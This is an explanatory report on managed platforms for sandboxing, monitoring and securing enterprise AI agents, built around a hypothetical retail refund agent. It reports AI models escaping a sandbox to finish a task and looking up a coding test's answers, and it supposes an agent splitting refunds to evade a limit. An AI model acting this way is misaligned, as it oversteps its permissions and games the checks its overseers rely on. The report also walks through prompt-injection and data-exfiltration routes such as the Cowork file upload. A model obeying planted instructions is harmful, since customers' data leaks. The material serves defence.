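# Managed platforms for sandboxing, monitoring and threat detection of AI agents in companies

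## What are managed security platforms for AI agents?

A managed security platform for AI agents is a service that companies buy to limit what agents can reach in their systems, record what agents do there and, in many products, stop actions that look harmful. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, running code or acting in other systems. Over the past year, companies have moved from chatbots, which only produce text, to agents that move money and change records, and many are nervous about it. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes firms that require a person to review critical decisions because agents elsewhere have leaked customer data, knocked important databases offline or deleted them. This review keeps agents in check but makes them wait for approval, which many users think defeats the point of having them.

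Some managed security platforms run the whole agent, some monitor agents that run elsewhere, and a few rent out little more than an isolated machine. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how an agent works.

### The loop inside an agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent, which is that it "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software that runs the loop, called the harness, passes text to the model and carries out what the model requests.

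Take an online retailer whose agent reads customers' e-mail, looks up their orders in a database and issues refunds. The job is a realistic one: ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) lists refunds among the tasks for which companies already rely on agents. When a customer writes that a parcel never came, the refund agent works roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles a text for the model. It contains the retailer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, anything saved from earlier conversations, and the e-mail.
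2. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness perform an action. Here it names the order-lookup tool and gives an order number.
3. The harness runs the lookup and appends the result to the text.
4. The model receives the longer text and returns another tool call, perhaps a refund of €40. The harness carries that out too.
5. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete, or when the harness reaches its limit on steps. The customer gets a reply.

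The model can act on a database or payment system only by outputting a request that other software carries out. A control can therefore inspect a request, such as one for a refund, and block it before the other software acts on it. Security engineers call the place where this check happens an enforcement point.

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. For example, a program called an MCP server can give the agent a tool for finding orders in the retailer's database. Even if the retailer vets that program thoroughly, the data it returns can still cause problems. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that auditing a connector, such as this server, does not guarantee that its data has been audited. An order record might well include a delivery note that the customer typed.

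This matters because agents don't separate their instructions from the text they read. In ordinary refund software, a programmer decides in advance what the program does with an e-mail, such as extracting the order number and ignoring the rest. An agent's model receives the retailer's instructions and the stranger's e-mail as one stretch of text, and its next tool call depends on all of it. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run in their own environments, and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in this way. The study excluded hosted coding assistants because vendors control them more tightly. Still, any agent that must read a customer's e-mail to answer it will have some version of the problem. Security instructions in the prompt don't solve it, because they only guide the model and later text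 can override them.

The other difference is permissions. A chatbot that falls for a misleading e-mail gives a bad answer. The refund agent pays out.

### What the refund agent can reach, and what could go wrong

Suppose the retailer gives its agent the following access:

- The support mailbox. The agent reads whatever anyone sends, and it can send replies to outside addresses.
- The order database, with names, home addresses, purchases and delivery notes.
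- The refund function of the payment system.
- A sandbox, meaning an execution environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. The agent uses it to run short scripts, for instance to open an attached spreadsheet or work out a partial refund.

Anthropic's engineers sort agent risks by where the harm starts. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. At the retailer, an employee might have the agent refund a friend's orders, or tell it to clear the backlog by evening and skip the delivery check.

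Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. For example, the refund agent could confuse two orders and pay the wrong customer. According to Anthropic's engineers, better models make fewer such mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The engineers have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test. Similarly, a refund agent with a €200 limit per payment might settle a €600 claim in three payments.

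The remaining category is outside attackers. Some of their attacks are conventional and target the harness or the network software around it. The one attack specific to language models is prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in text an agent reads and so divert it from its user's purpose. For example, an e-mail that looks like a complaint could contain an instruction for the model to include other customers' addresses in its reply. Attackers can also plant instructions in an attachment, a web page or the delivery note in the order database.

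A customer who lies about a missing parcel does not fit neatly into this scheme. He is an outsider seeking money he isn't owed, but he has planted no instructions, and a human clerk might believe him too. Ordinary fraud like this could cause a good share of a refund agent's losses, and a product built to catch prompt injection might not detect any of it.

Anthropic's engineers split risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. They say better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, while each new permission increases the potential damage. Some of that damage is easy to prevent. If the retailer gives the agent read-only access to the order database, no e-mail can make it alter or delete an order through that connection. But the agent can still read every order and send e-mail to any address, so the data can still leak.

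### Sandboxing, monitoring and threat detection

Sandboxing limits what an agent can reach. It usually includes egress control, which restricts the outside destinations a sandbox can contact. If a malicious spreadsheet takes over one of the refund agent's scripts, the script runs on an isolated machine with few files and, ideally, nowhere to send them. Anthropic also keeps passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that in an earlier design, these credentials sat beside model-written code, so an injected instruction only had to get the model to read its own environment to expose them.

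Anthropic's engineers prefer limits of this kind to human supervision because the more permission requests users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, saw, the less attention they paid to each. The agent used to ask for permission at each turn, and by the company's own count, users approved roughly 93% of the requests.

But a sandbox doesn't stop the refund agent from issuing a bad refund. The agent uses a payment tool that the retailer connected on purpose, and the sandbox allows everything the call needs. For the same reason, it doesn't stop a reply that contains somebody else's address.

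Monitoring records what the agent does, and hosted platforms typically keep this record as a session log. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, logs every model call, tool call and result, so a company can reconstruct a whole run afterwards, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. Several vendors export such records in OpenTelemetry, a common format, so a security team can load them into its SIEM, the system where it collects and searches logs from all its other systems. A complete log is useful, but an attack may not stand out in it. Anthropic's engineers point out that when planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

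Threat detection tools check whether an agent's action is harmful and may block it. They use methods ranging from fixed rules to separate language models that read the agent's traffic. A rule that forbids refunds above €200 gives consistent results but doesn't check whether the customer's parcel arrived. A model that reads the related e-mail alongside the proposed refund can detect a mismatch between them, but it will miss some cases. Vendors sell both methods as protection against harmful actions, although only the model detects threats in the usual sense.

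On 1 December 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud company, released a preview of Greenlight, a new variant of managed security platform. Companies define limits on an agent's behaviour, Greenlight converts them into formal rules, and AWS claims to prove mathematically that the agent will stay within them. Even if the proof works as advertised, it covers only the limits the company defined. If a retailer forgot to require that refunds go back to the original card, Greenlight would not stop its agent from sending them elsewhere.

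### What is for sale

In a hosted agent platform, the vendor runs the agent's harness, its sandbox or both. With Claude Managed Agents, for example, the customer defines the model, instructions and tools, and Anthropic supplies the agent loop, the sandbox and the stored history. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* still labelled the service a beta on 24 November 2026.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is closer to a set of separate components. AWS's *Overview* of the service, as of 23 November 2026, lists a managed harness that gives each session its own small virtual machine, a gateway that turns existing systems into MCP tools, a policy service that intercepts every tool call at that gateway before it runs, and a tracing service. Customers can use each component on its own and with models from other vendors.

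Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform also runs agents and their code, but Google focuses more on the traffic between agents and the systems they connect to. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, as of 24 November 2026, describes an identity for each agent, a registry of approved destinations, and a gateway that blocks any connection that an administrator has not explicitly allowed. A filter called Model Armor scans prompts and tool responses for injected instructions and sensitive data. *Managed Agent Platforms* (Levi, 2026), a comparison from July, found several of these components still in preview. Google's November page labels only the version of the gateway that covers other clouds as a preview, but buyers should check the page for each component before planning around it.

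Staff build OpenAI's ChatGPT Workspace Agents in their company's ChatGPT workspace, connect them to business applications and run them on a schedule or from Slack. As of July, Levi found detailed documentation on who may publish an agent and whose account it uses, but much less on the sandbox or egress control. By default, a person had to approve any action that changed something in a connected application.

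Agent security products instead start with the agents a company already has, often in places where the security team never put them. Microsoft sells Agent 365, which works with its Defender security software. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, which announced the product's general availability in spring 2026, covers agents built on Microsoft's own tools, agents from other software companies and assistants that employees install on their laptops. Microsoft also opened a preview that imports lists of agents from AWS and Google Cloud. It scheduled a feature that blocks misbehaving coding agents for public preview in June 2026, later than the inventory and oversight functions.

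Agent Security Index's *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026*, a directory updated on 17 November, compares 23 products and finds that most of them discover agents, monitor them and block unsafe actions. Its entries are based on the vendors' own sites, so they describe what each vendor offers but not how well it works. According to the directory, CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian suits agents on employees' laptops, Sysdig AI Defense builds its inventory from activity it observes in the operating system's kernel, and Zenity checks each agent action in real time. Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS and Cisco AI Defense are listed as broader suites that also include red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

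Sandbox services rent out isolated machines to run an agent's code and leave the rest of the agent to the customer or another vendor. Daytona, Modal and Vercel sell such services. Customers quoted in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* combine one of the three with Anthropic's agent loop, and cite control over the filesystem and installed software as reasons.

| Kind of product | What runs there | Sandboxing | Monitoring | Threat detection and blocking |
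|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent platform | The harness, the agent's code, or both | Yes, in varying published detail | Yes, for agents on the platform | Varies: approval requests, fixed rules, content filters |
| Agent security product | Usually nothing; the agents run elsewhere | Usually no | Yes, including a search for unregistered agents | Yes, though release stages differ by function |
| Sandbox service | The agent's code only | Yes | At most what happens inside the sandbox | Little beyond the sandbox's own limits |

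For the retailer, a sandbox service alone would contain the malicious spreadsheet but would not monitor the refund. A hosted platform would monitor both, but it would miss the coding assistant that someone on the warehouse team installed last week. An agent security product might find that assistant, but it could stop a bad refund only if the refund call passes through a point the product controls.

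These kinds of platform are becoming less distinct. Microsoft now offers cloud PCs for agents to work in, as a preview in the United States, and the directory of security products includes NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source sandbox. Anthropic has moved furthest from hosting everything itself. Its *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) describes a private beta, opened on 12 November, in which the customer runs the harness, the sandboxes, the credentials and the session history, and only requests to the model need to leave the customer's network. On 1 December, Anthropic announced a preview on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models. According to 界面's *Anthropic推出Claude Managed Agents预览版，支持在AWS环境中运行自主AI智能体* (2026), a Chinese news report, AWS hosts that version while the agent's data and code stay in the customer's AWS account.

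In the self-hosted beta, a company uses Anthropic's design but runs the system itself. According to Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026), the customer has to patch the server and database and set the firewall rules correctly. This is much of the work that companies buy a managed platform to avoid.

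## How does a managed sandbox contain an agent?

Whether the vendor or the customer runs it, a sandbox has to isolate the agent's code from the rest of the machine and limit which files the code can use and where it can send data. An agent that can't escape its virtual machine can still leak customer records over an open network, so the network settings deserve as much attention as the isolation technique.

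### Isolation techniques

A program makes a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data. These requests are called system calls. Isolation techniques differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls and what else depends on that kernel.

An operating-system sandbox is the lightest technique. The agent's code runs on the ordinary kernel of the host (the machine underneath the sandbox), and the kernel enforces extra rules about which files and connections the code may use. Seatbelt does this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The code starts with almost no delay and can use the programs already on the machine, so the technique suits coding assistants on a developer's laptop. But the code shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, and an attacker can escape through a flaw in the kernel or a gap in the rules.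 Gaps are easy to leave when the agent works among someone's real files.

A container gives code its own file system and process list, which normally hides the machine's other programs from it. Containers also start quickly. Modal, a sandbox service that works with Anthropic's agent loop, claims a start-up time of less than a second. But containers still share the host's kernel. Google Cloud Tech's *5 things every AI engineer should know about agent sandboxes* warns that if agent code runs on a shared kernel without isolation, a single kernel exploit can compromise a company's entire infrastructure. Google sells sandboxes and has an interest in the warning, but the concern is old in cloud computing, where programs sharing a kernel may belong to different customers.

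gVisor, an open-source program from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. A Linux filter called seccomp blocks the others. An attacker therefore has to defeat gVisor and then, usually, find a flaw in the host that the few remaining calls can trigger. The extra layer slows down programs that make many system calls, and software that relies on unusual kernel features may not run at all.

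A virtual machine has its own complete kernel and shares only the hardware and the hypervisor with its neighbours. The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. To escape, an attacker who controls the virtual machine's kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the simulated disk and network card that come with it. MicroVMs are virtual machines with most of the simulated devices removed, which lets them start in a fraction of a second.

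AgentCore runs each session in its own microVM, which AWS destroys when the session ends. As of June 2026, AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* states that AWS does not check which user belongs to which session, so the company using AgentCore has to do this in its own software. If the retailer's software sends two customers' e-mails to the same session, the microVM won't keep their data apart.

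A full virtual machine boots an entire operating system, takes longer to start than a microVM and uses more memory. It doesn't necessarily isolate better, since both depend on a hypervisor and the full virtual machine has more simulated devices to attack. Companies choose it because it runs more software and allows longer jobs. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that AWS now offers larger instances to complement its microVMs. Several agents can share a working directory on these instances, and AWS suggests that a coordinating agent in a microVM hand long jobs to worker agents on them. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* notes that the instances run in the customer's account under a different security model. If one agent corrupts a file in the shared directory, another agent can then take that file as input.

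Start-up time is becoming a weak reason to skip strong isolation. Google has a preview of sandboxes on Cloud Run, its service for running containers. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in Google's own demonstration, a service started, used and stopped 1,000 sandboxes with an average latency of half a second. The larger drawback now is the limit on what a sandbox can run. Google Cloud's *Code Execution*, as of June 2026, describes a sandbox that also starts in under a second but doesn't let customers install their own libraries. It can still handle simple tasks such as adding up a partial refund, but the restriction is inconvenient for a team with its own software.

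### File limits

The agent's code can only leak or damage files it can reach. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, gives its virtual machine access to only two folders on the computer, one that the user selects and one for settings. Anthropic offers three modes for such folders: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. Its engineers warn that a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, can lead the agent outside the permitted folder if the software checks the path before following the link.

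It also matters which component enforces the limit. In all four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the file rules ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could bypass the rules. A sandbox leaves enforcement to the kernel or the hypervisor, which the agent's code can't change. File permissions that the agent controls don't offer this protection. According to AWS's guidance, an agent can mark a file as unreadable on AgentCore's persistent file systems, but the mark has no effect because the agent is the only user in its microVM. A retailer that wants to protect a file from the agent has to keep it off the file system.

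Services also differ in how long they keep files. Each session in Claude Managed Agents gets a fresh container, and Cloud Run sandboxes discard whatever the code wrote. Google's Managed Agents API, a service for running custom agents, keeps a sandbox for seven days after the last interaction, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* (June 2026). Agents that use the same environment ID share the sandbox. Keeping files helps with work that takes days, but Anthropic's engineers warn that an instruction planted in a stored file can load again every time the agent starts. The refund agent has little reason to keep anything in its sandbox between e-mails, and a fresh sandbox for each e-mail prevents one customer's attachment from affecting the next customer's case.

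### What an allowed domain allows

Egress control usually works through a proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through. The proxy allows connections only to hosts on an approved list, called an allowlist. In Claude Managed Agents, this setting is called limited networking. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, as of 24 November 2026, explains that the sandbox can't reach any hosts until the customer lists some, and that a refused web request returns an error naming the blocked host. The security firm Pluto Security tested the service and found that the limits held, although some of Anthropic's own hosts stayed reachable regardless of the customer's list.

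Anthropic originally thought of an allowlist as a list of servers that the agent may talk to, but an outside report about Cowork changed that view. Cowork needs Anthropic's API to function, so its proxy allowed traffic to it. However, the same API accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account, and a malicious document got Claude to upload the user's files to an attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved destination.

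Anthropic's engineers now describe an allowed domain as a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves everything anyone can do through it. They fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that inspects requests to the API and passes only those with the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because a Cowork request looks like any other customer's request once it reaches Anthropic's servers.

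Some ordinary network settings give an agent access to sites where an attacker could receive stolen data. An agent that installs software needs package registries, the public servers that distribute code libraries. Claude Managed Agents has a single setting for this, which in November 2026 allowed access to 36 hosts, a list that Anthropic can change. They include GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where anyone can open an account and store files. OpenAI's *Shell*, the documentation for its hosted containers as of May 2026, tells customers to allow only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data, but the code example on the same page allows GitHub.

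NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, from a preview build of March 2026, describes a finer rule that applies only to the program Git and lets it download code from GitHub but not upload any. To tell a download from an upload, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which makes the proxy itself a sensitive component. Docker's *Policies* describes three presets. One allows all traffic, one blocks all of it, and Balanced blocks traffic by default but allows AI providers, package managers, code hosts and common cloud services. Balanced gives a lot of access to an agent that opens spreadsheets, such as the refund agent, whose scripts need no network access.

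An egress rule on the sandbox doesn't automatically cover tools that run elsewhere. Claude's web search and page-fetching tools run on Anthropic's servers. In July 2026, Levi found that locking down the sandbox's network didn't affect either tool. By late November, Anthropic had changed this, and the customer's allowlist now applies to both tools under limited networking. It still doesn't apply to them when the sandbox has unrestricted networking or runs on the customer's own infrastructure, so the customer has to restrict each tool separately in those cases.

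### Separating the log, the harness and the sandbox

In the first version of Claude Managed Agents, a single container held the session log, the harness and the sandbox, so the session was lost if the container failed. When it hung, engineers couldn't tell from outside whether the cause was a harness bug, a network fault or a dead container, and they often couldn't inspect it because it also held customer data.

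Anthropic then separated the harness, the sandbox and the session log. Suppose the refund agent needs to open an attached spreadsheet. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, by sending a name and an input and receiving text. The harness also writes each event to the session log, which is stored elsewhere. If the spreadsheet crashes the container, the harness passes the error to the model, which can try again in a new container. If the harness crashes, a replacement reads the log and continues from the last recorded event.

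An interrupted refund is harder to resume safely than an interrupted script. If the harness fails after the payment system has sent €40 but before the log has the result, the replacement harness finds a request with no result, and the agent may well send it again. The log doesn't show whether the refund went through, so the retailer's payment tool should refuse a second refund for the same claim.

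Code in the sandbox can no longer read the access tokens that used to be stored beside it; the next section explains where they went. Anthropic's engineers could have kept the old layout and given the tokens fewer permissions. They decided against relying on that because it assumes that Claude can't do much with a limited token, and that assumption gets weaker with every new model. The split should also keep the sandbox's code from altering the session log. It doesn't protect against the e-mail itself, because the harness still passes planted text to the model and carries out the calls that result.

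The separation also made the service faster. Previously every session waited for a container, even if it never ran code. Now the harness starts one only on request. By Anthropic's measurements, the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%.

In AgentCore Runtime, the agent's own program and the commands it runs share one microVM, and any code inside can obtain the credentials of the role that the customer gave the agent. According to AWS's guidance, its managed harness puts no further security layer between the caller and the microVM. Customers who want more separation can send scripts to AgentCore's Code Interpreter, which AWS says runs each session in its own microVM.

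### Why Anthropic contains three products in three ways

Anthropic's engineers match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise the agent. Users of claude.ai, its chat service, don't have to supervise code at all. The code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's machine, and its files are deleted when the session ends. The engineers therefore worried about protecting their own infrastructure and isolating customers from one another, and most of the work before launch was conventional network and authentication security. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and can't access the user's own files.

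Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is of little use without access to the user's files. At launch, it could read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. The typical user was a developer who could read a shell command and judge the risk. Within weeks, users were approving requests without much thought, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox that allows writing inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. Supervising this way depends on noticing that something has gone wrong, which gets harder as the agent's commands get longer.

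A privileged process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command. A command can therefore run without them if an injected prompt is persuasive enough or a tired user clicks to approve it. Anthropic could accept this risk for developers, but not for Cowork's users, most of whom can't tell what a shell command would delete, so it put Cowork in a full virtual machine. In the original design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside it could grant an exception.

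That design proved too brittle. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't tell the user what was wrong. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside it. Its engineers consider the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network. They also moved locally installed MCP servers out, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. Those servers are no longer contained, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust. The virtual machine also hides the agent's code from the company's EDR, the software that watches processes on its computers (discussed in a later section).

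No one at the retailer watches the refund agent overnight, and the people who prompt it are customers the retailer doesn't know. Like claude.ai, it needs a disposable sandbox on a remote server, with limits that don't depend on a person approving its actions.

### What the vendors switch on by default

Levi's comparison from July 2026 found that Claude Managed Agents allowed outbound traffic by default and that Google's Code Execution had no network access. The vendors' own pages give this picture:

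| Service | Where the agent's code runs | Outbound network by default | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents, environment created through the API | A Linux container per session | Open, except for a safety blocklist | 24 November 2026 |
| Claude Managed Agents, sandbox set up in Claude Studio | A Linux container | Limited | 24 November 2026 |
| OpenAI hosted shell | A hosted container | None | May 2026 |
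| OpenAI Workspace Agents | No isolation details | No details | 29 April 2026 |
| Google Code Execution | An isolated sandbox | None | June 2026 |
| Google Managed Agents API | An isolated Linux sandbox | None | June 2026 |
| AWS Code Interpreter, built-in version | A microVM per session | AWS's most restrictive setting | May 2026 |
| AWS Code Interpreter, custom version | A microVM per session | No default; the customer has to choose | May 2026 |

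Anthropic has made limited networking the default for sandboxes that customers set up through Claude Studio, according to its *Cloud sandbox reference*, but environments created through the API still start with open access. Shell commands also run without approval unless the customer changes that setting. Anthropic recommends limited networking unless the agent must reach sites that the customer can't list in advance. Anthropic has the most open network default in the table, although by Levi's account it has published the most about containment. A company that builds through the API should change that default before the agent reads any e-mail.

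OpenAI's hosted containers start without outbound access. To allow it, an administrator has to approve domains for the whole organisation and the developer has to name the ones each request needs; a request for any other domain fails. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar restriction in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts have full internet access, but the connection is off by default once the agent takes over.

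The table lacks details for Workspace Agents, the OpenAI product closest to the refund agent. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) covers approvals, roles and logs at length but doesn't describe the sandbox or any egress rule. Levi notes that Codex powers these agents, so they may well have the same protection as Codex, but a buyer should get written confirmation.

Google's page on the Managed Agents API states that the sandbox has no external network access until the customer sets an allowlist. An earlier line on the page confusingly lists network isolation as "disabled by default", which read literally means the network is open.

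AWS's Code Interpreter has three network modes, called Public, VPC (a connection to the customer's private network) and Sandbox. The name Sandbox can mislead, since the mode still reaches some AWS services, including S3, Amazon's file storage, according to AWS's *Resource management*. Many companies and individuals keep files in S3, so a buyer should ask which storage the interpreter's permissions let it write to. AWS evidently doesn't regard the mode as fully isolated either, because its *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, an automated compliance rule, fails custom interpreters in Sandbox or Public mode. AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration* makes the choice of mode mandatory for custom interpreters, so nobody gets an open network by leaving the field blank. For AgentCore Runtime, which hosts whole agents, AWS's *bedrockagentcore-runtime-private-network-required*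 flags any that have public network access.

### An e-mail that asks for customer records

Suppose the retailer's agent receives a complaint with planted instructions to collect customer records and send them out, and the model follows the instructions. The agent looks up the orders through its database tool. The sandbox doesn't block that call because it runs through the harness, and the records are now in the text the model works from.

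If the agent then writes a script to send the records to an outside server, egress control determines whether they leave the sandbox. With limited networking and an empty allowlist, the proxy refuses the connection. Google's Code Execution and OpenAI's hosted containers would also block the transfer by default. A Claude environment created through the API with default settings would allow it unless the server was on the safety blocklist. The isolation technique makes no difference here, because the script never tries to escape the sandbox, and a microVM and a container would both leak the records if the network were open.

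If the retailer has allowed package hosts so that scripts can install libraries, a rule that checks only the hostname also allows uploads to a stranger's account on the same site. A rule that also checks the type of request can block those uploads while still allowing library downloads.

The agent might bypass the sandbox by putting the records in its e-mail reply, which the sandbox's egress rules don't cover. The retailer could limit what leaks this way by having the database tool return only orders placed from the sender's own address. The attacker could then extract only data about his own purchases. The retailer could also restrict the e-mail tool. OpenAI, for example, lets administrators limit the values that Workspace Agents may pass to a connected application. But a rule that the agent may only reply to the sender wouldn't help, because the sender is the attacker.

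Refunds follow the same path as the reply. No sandbox would stop the agent from paying a customer who lies about a parcel, refunding the wrong order, or following a planted instruction to approve a refund against the shop's policy. The retailer has to catch these refunds at the payment tool or before the harness calls it.

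## Whose credentials does an agent use, and where are they kept?

A perfectly isolated agent can still misuse any permission it holds. If an e-mail misleads the refund agent, the damage depends on what the order database, mail server and payment system will accept from the agent. These systems check the credential sent with each request, such as a password, key or access token. The credential doesn't show whether an honest complaint or a planted instruction led to the request.

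Storing a credential safely and limiting what it allows are therefore separate jobs. If the retailer locks away a payment key with full rights, a thief can't copy the key, but a misled agent can still request any payment the key allows. Theft is worse in one respect, because the thief can use the key from another computer, outside the harness's limits and logs. In Anthropic's earlier design, an attacker with stolen tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions and given them work.

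VentureBeat reported in May 2026, without citing figures, that agents in most production deployments still carry their tokens. The large vendors now offer several ways to avoid this.

### Anthropic's vault and proxy

Claude Managed Agents uses a vault, a store for credentials outside the sandbox. Each vault is meant to hold one end user's credentials. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, which labelled the feature a beta in November 2026, describes the setup, and the company's engineers have explained the proxy behind it. An order lookup through an MCP server works like this:

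1. The retailer stores the order server's token in a vault. Its software names that vault when it starts a session.
2. The model requests a lookup. The call goes to a proxy, together with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy uses the session token to fetch the matching credential from the vault.
4. The proxy calls the order server with that credential and returns the result.

Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the order server's token, so no e-mail can persuade the model to reveal it.

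Scripts in the sandbox sometimes need a key too. Anthropic puts a meaningless placeholder in the sandbox and swaps it for the real key when a request leaves. The customer can list the hosts that may receive the key. Without such a list, a malicious script could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the real key would arrive there. This list is separate from the sandbox's egress control.

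Customers can also restrict the swap to a request's headers, where most services expect a key. If they omit this setting, Anthropic swaps placeholders in the body as well. The body often contains material the agent is working on, so an agent tricked into writing the placeholder into a shared note could publish the real key there.

The swap only covers outgoing requests. If a script uses the key to log in and gets a temporary token back, that token enters the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to do such exchanges themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Programs that use the key to compute a signature won't work, because they would sign with the placeholder.

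By October 2026, OpenAI had a very similar design in its Agents API, a service for developers that is separate from Workspace Agents. According to the API's documentation, deleting a stored credential does not revoke the original token or stop a running session. After a leak, the company using the agent has to revoke the token with the service that issued it.

A vault gives less protection against other software in the same company. Agents are kept in workspaces, which are divisions of an account. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace can use any vault in it. A developer testing a newsletter agent could attach the refund agent's vault and issue refunds without seeing the payment key. The November version describes no narrower limit, so the retailer should give the refund agent its own workspace and issue few API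 keys for that workspace.

### Google's identity for each agent

Software on a cloud service usually logs in through a service account, an account for programs instead of people. Several programs often share one, and developers can create keys for it that stay valid for a long time. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, as of August 2026, describes a replacement for agents:

1. When a company deploys an agent, Google gives it a unique name and a certificate, a digital document that proves the agent's identity. The certificate is valid for 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically.
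2. An administrator grants permissions to that name, much as for an employee.
3. To use a Google Cloud service, the agent requests an access token that Google binds to the certificate.
4. The service accepts the token only from the environment in which the agent is supposed to run.

A thief who copies the token therefore can't use it elsewhere. But a misled agent is still in the right environment with a valid certificate, so permissions, not token binding, have to stop its bad requests. Google lets administrators limit the resources an agent can reach, and the limit applies even if someone later grants the agent more access. Levi found in July 2026 that rules at Google's gateway can also restrict an agent to tools labelled read-only, though this protection depends on the labels being accurate.

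Many agents also need services outside Google, such as a payment provider. Google stores the keys for these in a component called the auth manager. In August, the auth manager's support for API keys and for OAuth, a standard for granting a program access without sharing a password, was still in preview. Google says that the agent can never access a user's raw credential when a company combines Agent Identity with Google's gateway and Gemini Enterprise. In Google's general description, however, the agent retrieves credentials from the auth manager, so a company with a different setup should check whether the agent's code can read them.

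### OpenAI's user accounts and shared accounts

The builder of a Workspace Agent chooses between two kinds of login for each connected application. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, as of November 2026, calls them end-user accounts and agent-owned accounts. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent logs in as themselves, so an employee who can't open the payroll folder can't open it through the agent either. With an agent-owned account, everyone who runs the agent uses one shared connection.

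Suppose the retailer's head of support builds the refund agent and connects it to her own payment login. A trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds can then ask the agent for one, and the payment system will treat the request as if the head of support had made it. OpenAI warns about this and recommends a service account with only the access the agent needs. Administrators can also control who publishes agents with shared connections.

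Some agents have to use a shared account. OpenAI explains that Slack can't pause a run to let each person log in, so every application connected to a Slack agent needs a shared connection. If the builder sets the agent to answer every message in a channel, anyone who can post there can trigger it. Other unattended agents, such as a refund agent that answers e-mail overnight, have the same problem.

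Builders can switch off OpenAI's default approval requests for write actions. Limits on what the agent may pass to an application, such as allowing e-mail only to one domain, don't filter what the application returns. For example, a builder can block searches for the word "confidential", but another search may still return an e-mail that contains it. The only dependable way to keep data from the agent is to give it an account that can't read the data.

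### Default roles on AWS

A company can also give an agent too many permissions by accepting a default. On AWS, an agent acts through an execution role, a set of permissions AgentCore uses when running the agent. AWS's starter toolkit, a program for deploying agents quickly, creates this role automatically if the developer doesn't choose one.

In March 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that the default role can include full access to DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, and to all passwords and keys in Secrets Manager. The article said the role could also read every S3 file store in the account. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit's page as of June 2026, lists the role's permissions, which include none of these three. They do let an agent download every container image in the account, including those of unrelated software.

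The printed role may not match the roles the toolkit created. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, examined a generated role and found permissions the page doesn't list. An agent with this role could read the stored memories of all other agents in the account, run code in any of their code interpreters, and start any other agent. An attacker who took over one agent could use it to reach the rest. Palo Alto Networks sells products that look for such roles, but AWS accepted the substance of the finding. It told the researchers that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation.

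AWS now recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI. As of November 2026, AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* says to use broad deployment permissions only for development and testing. Its example execution role still gives access to all container images, but not to S3, DynamoDB or Secrets Manager. The role also includes permission to issue access tokens for any user ID the caller supplies, without verifying the ID. AWS advises customers to deny that permission in production if their software can use signed login tokens instead, so a team that copies the example may have to edit it.

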